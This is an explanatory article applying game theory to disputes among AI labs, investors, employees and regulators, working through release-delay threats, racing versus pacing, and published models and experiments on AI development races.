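# Game-theoretic models of conflict among AI labs, investors, employees and regulators

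## What does it take to describe a dispute at an AI company as a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book, and researchers have since applied it to arms races, price wars, wage talks and the mating of coral reef fish. At an AI company, deciding whether to overrule the people who ran the safety tests is a problem for game theory, because those people will react and a sensible manager considers their reaction beforehand. Working out how many processors the company needs is not, since processors do not react to plans.

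Disputes over advanced AI mostly involve four groups, and each controls something that the others need. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, hold those models and decide when to release them and to whom. Investors control the money and computing power that a lab needs in large amounts to train its next model. Employees supply skilled labour that a lab would struggle to replace quickly, and they know things about the models that outsiders do not. Regulators, the government bodies with authority over labs, can demand information, impose fines or forbid a release.

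A real dispute of this kind became public in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two labs and reported that many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In July, employees of several large AI companies had already asked the US government for a more cautious approach, in a letter that vice presidents at Meta and Google also supported (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026).

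To model a dispute at an AI company as a game, an analyst has to specify who the players are, what each can do, the order in which they act, what each knows when acting, and how much each values every possible outcome. A small invented case is enough to illustrate all five.

### Two months of testing

A lab has finished a new model. Its safety staff ask management for two more months of testing and say they will quit if management releases the model now.

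The players are management and staff. A player is a person, group or organisation that is treated in the model as making one choice at a time for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as candidates. Treating a few hundred employees as one player is still a considerable simplification. Investors and regulators make no choices in this game and matter only through their effect on what management and staff stand to gain or lose. For example, part of what management gains from an early release is the goodwill of investors.

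Management moves first and either delays or releases. If it delays, the game is over. If it releases, staff see this and then either stay or quit. Each player assigns each ending a payoff, a number that measures how much the player values it.

| Ending | Management's payoff | Staff's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Management delays | 2 | 2 |
| Management releases, staff stay | 5 | −1 |
| Management releases, staff quit | −5 | −3 |

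Management would like to release early and keep its staff, but it would rather wait than lose them. Staff dislike an early release, but quitting would not undo it and would cost them their salaries, so their payoff from quitting (−3) is lower than their payoff from staying (−1).

Backward induction solves a game like this by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If management has released the model, staff get −1 from staying and −3 from quitting, so they stay. Management can work out in advance that their threat to quit is empty, so it knows that releasing the model will bring it 5, not the −5 it would get if they quit. Since a delay would bring it only 2, it releases the model.

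If a rival lab offers the staff jobs, their payoff from quitting rises from −3 to 0. They would then quit after a release, because staying would give them −1. Releasing would therefore give management −5, so it delays, and both sides get 2. The offer reverses management's decision even though nobody quits to accept it and management's payoffs for each outcome are the same as before.

A player's *outside option* is what that player gets by leaving the relationship or if talks fail. A *credible threat* is one that the player making it would find worth carrying out. In the testing dispute, the threat becomes credible once the outside option is worth more than −1, so an offer that raised the option's value only from −3 to −2 would not make the threat credible.

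Economists have found a similar threshold in bargaining over money. Suppose two people are dividing 10 and would split it evenly if neither had an alternative. One of them then finds an alternative worth 4. An older method predicts that this person will get the 4 plus half of the remaining 6, which makes 7. According to the principle in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, the split stays at 5 each, because nobody would give up 5 to get 4. An alternative worth 6 would change the split to 6 and 4. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both predictions on people in *An outside option experiment*, and the threshold version performed well against the older one.

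*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who brings a better offer to their present employer. The worker may end up leaving, whereas in earlier models the worker could credibly threaten to leave but never did.

### Strategies and equilibria

A *strategy* specifies what a player will do at every point where that player might have to choose, including points the game may never reach. Staff in the testing dispute have two strategies because they can plan either to stay or to quit if management releases. The table below pairs these with management's two strategies in the version without the job offer, and lists management's payoff first.

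| | Staff would stay | Staff would quit |
|---|---|---|
| Management delays | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Management releases | 5, −1 | −5, −3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Backward induction led to one equilibrium, in which management releases and staff stay. In the table's other equilibrium, management delays and staff plan to quit if it releases. Management has no reason to switch, because it would get −5 by releasing. Staff have no reason to switch either, because they get 2 when management delays, whatever they planned to do after a release.

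That equilibrium depends on a bluff. In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria by requiring the players' strategies to be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including the parts that nobody expects to reach. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, as this is called, players would carry out every threat and promise if the moment came. Without the job offer, management releases in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, but with the offer, it delays.

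Selten built on work by the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied how people make threats believable. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that a bargainer can gain by making some of its own options worse. For example, a general might burn the bridges behind an army so that the enemy knows the army will not retreat. Safety staff with no job offer could do something similar by publicly pledging to quit if management releases the model. If the embarrassment of breaking the pledge lowers their payoff by 3, staying after a release is worth −4 instead of −1. Quitting, at −3, becomes the better choice, so management delays the release. This is dangerous when both sides do it. If management has also committed to a release date it cannot move, the model is released, the staff quit,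 and management ends with −5 and the staff with −3.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two simple games come up so often that they have names. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
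| Both defect | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The *prisoner's dilemma* is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Cooperating means keeping silent, and defecting means confessing and incriminating the other. If the other suspect keeps silent, confessing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other confesses, it brings 2 instead of 0. Each suspect therefore does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping silent. Letting them talk beforehand does not help, since each would still gain by breaking an agreement to keep silent. Letting one of them go first does not help either, because the second would confess even after seeing the first keep silent, and the first can foresee that.

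In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both Nash equilibria, and the obstacle to cooperation is the hunters' lack of confidence in each other. If a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare and 0 from hunting stag alone, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner seems at least 75% likely to do the same, since a 75% chance of 4 is worth the same as a certain 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that a player with no idea what the partner will do, who therefore treats both choices as equally likely, should go after the hare. If both hunters reason this way, they miss the better equilibrium.

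A dispute can look the same from outside whether it is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedies differ. Believable reassurance is enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoff from defecting.

### What the players know

In the testing dispute, staff see management's decision before making their own. Game theorists call this *perfect information*, meaning that everyone who moves knows all the moves made so far. The two suspects lack it, as do any players who choose without learning of each other's choice. If one lab fixes its plans in March and a rival fixes its own in May without knowing the first lab's plans, game theory treats the moves as simultaneous.

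Players can also be unsure of one another's payoffs, which economists call *incomplete information*. Suppose management does not know whether its staff have the rival's offer, and believes with probability *p* that they do. Staff with an offer will quit after a release and staff without one will stay, so a release is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 5 − 10*p*, to management on average. A delay is worth 2, so management should delay if *p* is above 0.3. Schelling saw that a threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. In this game, staff can deter a release if management sees somewhat more than a 30% risk that they will leave.

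Backward induction used only the order of the payoffs, so 5 could have been 500 without changing the result. That calculation also depends on the gaps between them, because players are now weighing risks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined those gaps in terms of gambles. Payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 for management mean that it would be indifferent between a certain delay and a gamble with a 70% chance of releasing and keeping its staff and a 30% chance of releasing and losing them. This method doesn't allow a comparison between management's 2 and the staff's 2.

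A player sometimes does best by being unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* is a plan to choose among several actions with set probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a fugitive who must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. If the bridges are equally safe, each player picks one at random and the fugitive escapes two times in three. If instead falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second bridge and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third, then in equilibrium the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the cobra bridge 37%. The fugitive chooses the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer is most likely to be waiting at the safe one.

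Players also reason about what the others know. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although the others learn nothing new about the instructor. Employees who privately doubt a model's safety can be in the same position until one of them says so at a meeting.

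Backward induction depends on such knowledge. To solve the testing game, management must know the staff's payoffs and know that they will act on them. In games with more moves, the first player also has to know what the second knows about the first, and these requirements multiply quickly. If the staff have kept an offer secret, management believes their threat to leave is empty and releases the model. The staff then leave, management gets −5 and the staff get 0. If the staff had disclosed the offer, management would have delayed the release and both would have been better off.

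### Moral aims, and what a model is for

These definitions don't require players to be selfish. A payoff covers everything a player cares about, so the staff's −1 could consist entirely of worry about harm to the public. Good intentions also don't guarantee good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one who wants only to feed starving children in Calcutta and another who wants only to feed those in Bogota. Each nominates a city to an aid agency. If the agency gives most when both name the same city, less when each names the other's, and least when each names their own, the saints are in a prisoner's dilemma.

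Moral aims can change the answer, though. Some employees would rather lose their income than work for a lab that had released a model they thought dangerous. For them, quitting is worth more than −1 even with no job waiting, so their threat to quit is credible without help from a rival. An analyst who gave them −3 would be describing the wrong game, so the analyst should have evidence for such numbers that is independent of the outcome. Anyone who picks payoffs after the event can make almost any behaviour look like an equilibrium.

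Modelling a dispute as a game can explain events that would otherwise look odd, such as why a job offer that nobody accepts can move a release date. It can also yield predictions. For example, if hiring freezes across the industry, staff who complain as loudly as they did last year should win less testing time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates the question of whether people behave as the theory predicts from whether it would be rational for them to do so, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If behaviour settles into a pattern that is not an equilibrium of the model, the most likely fault is in the analyst's account of the payoffs, the available choices or the players' information.

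The last use is writing rules. In *mechanism design*, economists start from the result they want and look for changes to the game that would make it an equilibrium. In the testing dispute without the job offer, a regulator could impose a guaranteed penalty that lowers management's payoff by 4 if it releases before the tests are complete. Releasing would then bring management 1 instead of 5, and management would delay without anyone threatening to quit. With the rival's offer and no penalty, however, a contract that barred departing staff from working for competitors would push their outside option back towards −3, and management would release.

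## Why would AI labs race if each would rather slow down?

The testing dispute took place within one lab, but much of what management gains from an early release depends on what other labs do. A lab *races* when it develops new capabilities as fast as it can, and *paces* when it develops them only as fast as its safety work can keep up. People in the industry object to pacing because a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

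Many commentators conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all labs race although all would prefer that everybody slowed down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that powerful countries and companies should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They treat the prisoner's dilemma claim as a central part of that view. If the race is instead an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to slow down as long as the others do, believable reassurance would be enough to slow it, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

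### One race at four levels of risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a race between two companies. In each round, both companies choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns a company more in that round. Against a rival that chooses safe development, it earns 2.4 rather than 1, and against a rival that chooses unsafe development, it earns 2 rather than 0.6.

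The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it takes nine rounds on average. The company in front wins 100, and companies that tie split the prize. A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk *p*.

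If each company picks one kind of development and sticks to it, two safe companies tie and get 59 each, with 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. A safe company facing an unsafe one loses the race and keeps 5.4. Its rival collects 100 plus 21.6 but loses everything with probability *p*, so its average payoff is 121.6(1 − *p*). Two unsafe companies get 68(1 − *p*) each on average.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Type of game |
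|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both prefer joint unsafe development |
| 30% | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Assurance game |
| 95% | 59 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Only safe development is stable |

The boundaries come from setting pairs of these payoffs equal. If 68(1 − *p*) is more than 59, which means a risk below about 13%, the companies race and are both better off than if both had developed safely. When its rival develops safely, a company does better developing unsafely if 121.6(1 − *p*) is more than 59, or up to a risk of 51.5%. When its rival develops unsafely, it does better developing unsafely too if 68(1 − *p*) is more than 5.4, or up to a risk of 92.1%. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma between 13% and 51.5%, and an assurance game between 51.5% and 92.1%. Above 92.1%, a company does better developing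 safely whatever its rival does.

In this model, cooperation gets easier as danger rises, including within the assurance range. At a maximum risk of 60%, a company should develop safely only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, that threshold falls to 3%, because the company would gain very little by beating a safe rival.

These boundaries hold only for companies that never change course. If companies can react to each other, one that always develops safely is easy to exploit. Its rival can develop unsafely in the first round only and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, the rival takes the whole prize while running a ninth of the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore found that when companies can use conditional strategies, it is not an equilibrium for both to always develop safely at any of the three risk levels studied (10%, 60%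 and 90%). At 90%, the only equilibrium has both companies start safely and then copy each other's last move, and this restraint depends on further conditions.

### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company in one race against another participant, for a prize worth £2. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

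The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no difference, although the table above puts both in the assurance range, with the 90% group much nearer the safe end. The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% and 43% in the others. Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the risk level from zero. Attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how people played.

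The rival's previous move mattered much more. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits an assurance game, in which expecting a reckless rival is a good reason to be reckless, but it also fits simple tit-for-tat, which people play in many other experiments.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for its role is thin. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the calculation (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate runs in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely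 to play unsafe than those behind. The researchers examined these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and they describe them as associations, not causes.

### How language models played it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) ran the same race with seven language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it most often, at 73% to 83%. People had chosen it 56% of the time in those rounds.

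Similar averages can come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to what theory predicts. Pham and colleagues rebuilt an evolutionary model of the race, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and it gave 99% unsafe play at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest. At the highest risk, people chose unsafe development far more often than the evolutionary model predicted.

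The researchers also told some models what kind of executive ran their company. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst using such models to simulate a dispute between labs could therefore greatly change the result by changing a sentence in the prompt.

Recklessness did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. When GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it was more reckless in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the executive was described as daring, it was more reckless in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal has little to do with how the model reacts to leading.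 Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so the players in front tend to be those that were already reckless. The same problem makes the human result on falling behind hard to interpret.

A model can also give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not test the seven players this way, so nobody knows how far the stronger ones reasoned about payoffs.

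### When labs choose how much safety to buy

Real labs can choose how much testing to do, from none to years of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) around that choice. Most later work on AI races derives from this model, including *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts it to companies. In the model, teams differ in capability, precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. All teams have the same level of *enmity*, which is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster.

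Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The safety level runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. One team's capability is 0.3 higher. If enmity is 1, the trailing team gets nothing from a rival's victory, so it will cut its safety almost to zero for a chance to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%.

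If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The trailing team's expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than 0.3, so it stays behind. The chance of disaster falls to 40% because the teams mind losing less, even though their capabilities and their concern about disaster haven't changed.

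Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that disaster becomes more likely when teams know too much about a rival's progress, according to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm the race by making labs more open, although openness about precautions differs from openness about progress.

A careful team that wins this race makes everyone safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied a contest in which careful players have no such effect, because all players end up with a working technology and the least restrained player determines how much danger everyone faces. Nobody knows in advance how much restraint is needed.

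In this contest, any player more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its rules and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. So in any equilibrium where players do not randomise, all are equally reckless, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. The player who most wants to win determines which levels of recklessness are stable, because that player is the most tempted to go further. Appointing a more cautious chief executive at one lab would change nothing in this model unless that lab had been the most reckless.

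It is also always an equilibrium for all labs to be completely reckless, because a lab that held back alone would lower its own chance of winning without reducing the danger. In the experiment's race, a company could protect itself from a high risk by developing safely. Developing safely can protect a lab from a lawsuit over its own product, but not from a catastrophe that a rival causes.

Polborn sets the loss from catastrophe at 1 and measures the value of winning against it. A player who values winning at 0.1 would accept a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe in return for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning and surviving. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, which corresponds to a value of zero. Most people would accept some added risk for a better chance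 of winning. If a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every player drops all restraint, even if they place only a tiny value on winning.

### Does it help to have fewer labs?

Polborn found that two rivals are worse than many, but this holds only if the most eager player fears catastrophe more than it wants to win. With more players, one player's loosening is less likely to change who wins. The pressure to loosen is proportional to (*N* − 1)*v* / [*N*(*N* + *v*)], where *N* is the number of players and *v* is how much the most eager player values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe. If *v* is 0.1, this expression is 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five. If *v* is 2, it rises from 0.25 for two players to 0.27 for three.

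A year later, Polborn reached the opposite conclusion with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, using a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Dziuda attributed the added risk to firms trying to outpace one another (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

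An additional lab reduces the reward for recklessness in the 2025 contest model, but in the 2026 race model it takes a share of a fixed pool of resources and shifts more of that pool towards speed. A competition authority deciding whether to allow two labs to merge would need to know which effect is larger, and it can't learn that from these models. The 2026 model fits the industry better in one respect, because labs have to divide scarce computing power between capability and safety work.

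Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. Below that size, they expect to gain from it.

An invented example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 10 if doom occurs, and the first firm to build AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average. If a rival wins, a firm gets no prize but faces the same risk, so its average payoff is −6. With five equally matched firms, each has a one-in-five chance of −2 and a four-in-five chance of −6, which averages −5.2. A firm that drops out gets −6 if the others carry on as before. Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

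Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every firm could give each one something it can't get by stopping alone.

The critical size also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also lower the risk of doom in a market with few firms, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk in a crowded market. A government that restricted chips without checking how many firms were competing could therefore raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in believable commitments. If one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

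Gan is less hopeful about what one lab can achieve. In Gan's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. When the labs race, they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

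Gan separates two reasons for the gap: labs compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the competition closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe if it is done first, but much less if it is done second, with an average of 65% over the two orders. These figures rest on assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the 18 months and the 75%. Gan then set the competition to be exactly strong enough to produce that speed. The calculation therefore shows how fierce the rivalry would have to be, but Gan did not separately measure how fierce it is.

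In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Better safety work could lower the risk at any given speed. But each lab would still gain as much from going faster, so Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

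Labs also compete over when to release a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows. Because AI companies build on similar methods, one firm's product is more likely to be unsafe if the other's is.

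Two invented cases show how labs in the same set-up might either rush or delay. In both, the market is worth 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe release costs 160 in liability, and the products are either both safe or both unsafe. In the first case, private tests are perfect, there is a 40% chance that the products are unsafe, and an early mover keeps 70% of the market. In the second, the tests are uninformative, there is a 50% chance that the products are unsafe, and an early mover keeps 55%.

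| Choices in the first period | Perfect tests | Useless tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| First releases, second waits | 38, 18 | −2.5, 22.5 |
| Both release | 28, 28 | 10, 10 |

With perfect tests, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and get 28 instead of the 30 they would get if both waited. Nobody learns anything from the early release that a private test would not have shown. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the early mover's advantage grows and the firms' technologies become more alike.

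When tests are useless, the firms are again in a prisoner's dilemma, but this time the temptation is to wait. Each firm would like its rival to release first and show whether the technology is safe, so both wait and get nothing, although each would have made 10 if both had released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. If an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, society may well be better off when both firms wait.

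Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the market typically moves from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry. At still higher risks, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly. For some parameter values there are two equilibria, and in one of them each firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. They call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and it has the structure of an assurance game. These results assume that an unsafe product can be withdrawn, so they apply better to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice than to a system that has escaped its developer's control.

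### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

Philosophers who deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma mostly dispute the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. They add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, racing is a mistake even for a player that cares only about itself.

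Roussel and colleagues model a version of this argument numerically, with two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field). If neither state loses control of its AI, the winner gets 1 and, in the winner-takes-all case, the loser gets 0. If either state loses control, both lose *C*. A winning state has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing also improves the odds of winning. In one of the cases they plot, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

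In that case, their formulas make the game a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below about 1.6 and an assurance game if *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. Each state's fear of the catastrophe has to be large compared with its wish to win, but it doesn't have to be infinite. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the assurance range begins at about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the other races.

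As in the two-company experiment, rising danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game and then into a game in which restraint is best whatever the other player does. This is good evidence against the claim that any race for a valuable prize must be a prisoner's dilemma. But the result depends on a state that pauses still having some chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe. In Polborn's contest, restraint by one player never makes anyone safer, so joint recklessness stays stable however terrible the catastrophe is.

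The best reply to the philosophers is that their arithmetic is right but won't stop the race. Leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may be lower than the real danger, and some may fear defeat more than catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is currently limited room for a pause, but they argue that growing concern among experts and the public is widening it.

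Leaders who fear catastrophe enough to prefer a joint pause may still not trust each other. If *C* is 2 in the case above, the race is an assurance game, but a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure its rival will too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes as a leading voice on the other side, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful. Someone who shares that view can accept that the race is an assurance game and still expect everyone to race.

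The reply is a convincing forecast of what happens when labs cannot check on their rivals, but it does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma differs from an assurance game in what a lab would do if it knew that all its rivals had slowed down. In an assurance game, the lab would slow down too, so inspections that proved the others had done so would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would use the chance to pull ahead, so inspections would help only if they led to penalties.

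The five-firm example shows why the answer is hard to guess from outside. If four of the firms stopped and the risk of doom stayed at 60%, the last firm would also stop, because continuing would be worth −2 to it. But a firm with no rivals could spend much more on safety. If that cut the risk to 20%, continuing would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the firm would continue alone. The other four would foresee this and have less reason to stop. An analyst would need evidence of what each lab expects to gain and fears to lose in order to classify the race between actual labs.

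## When can rival labs restrain one another without a regulator?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Some critics feared that government intervention would mostly protect the companies already in the lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether firms that care only about profit could keep to a safe pace without such intervention.

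In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, each team chooses its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, so each must consider how its rival will respond.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk rises with the firm's distance above the threshold.

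A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm's profit grows by α − β a year if both race, and by *g*(α − β) a year if both pace by staying exactly at the threshold.

If a firm discounts future profit at rate *r*, a stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate is worth 1 divided by *r* minus that growth rate. Joint pacing is therefore worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]. Firms that race also face a yearly hazard λ of losing everything, which reduces the value of future profit just as a higher discount rate would. If the hazard is constant, joint racing is worth 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

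λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the hazard they avoid.

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, so joint pacing is better for them if racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year. In the model, the hazard rises as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth the same.

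Restraint can't last if joint racing is worth more to the firms than pacing. A firm that breaks away and races will always get at least the value of joint racing, because its rival can't overtake it or make the frontier any more dangerous. If pacing is worth more, each firm can deter the other by threatening to race as soon as the other does.

The table adds some invented numbers, with α at 0.3, β at 0.2 and *r* at 0.15.

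| Effective hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

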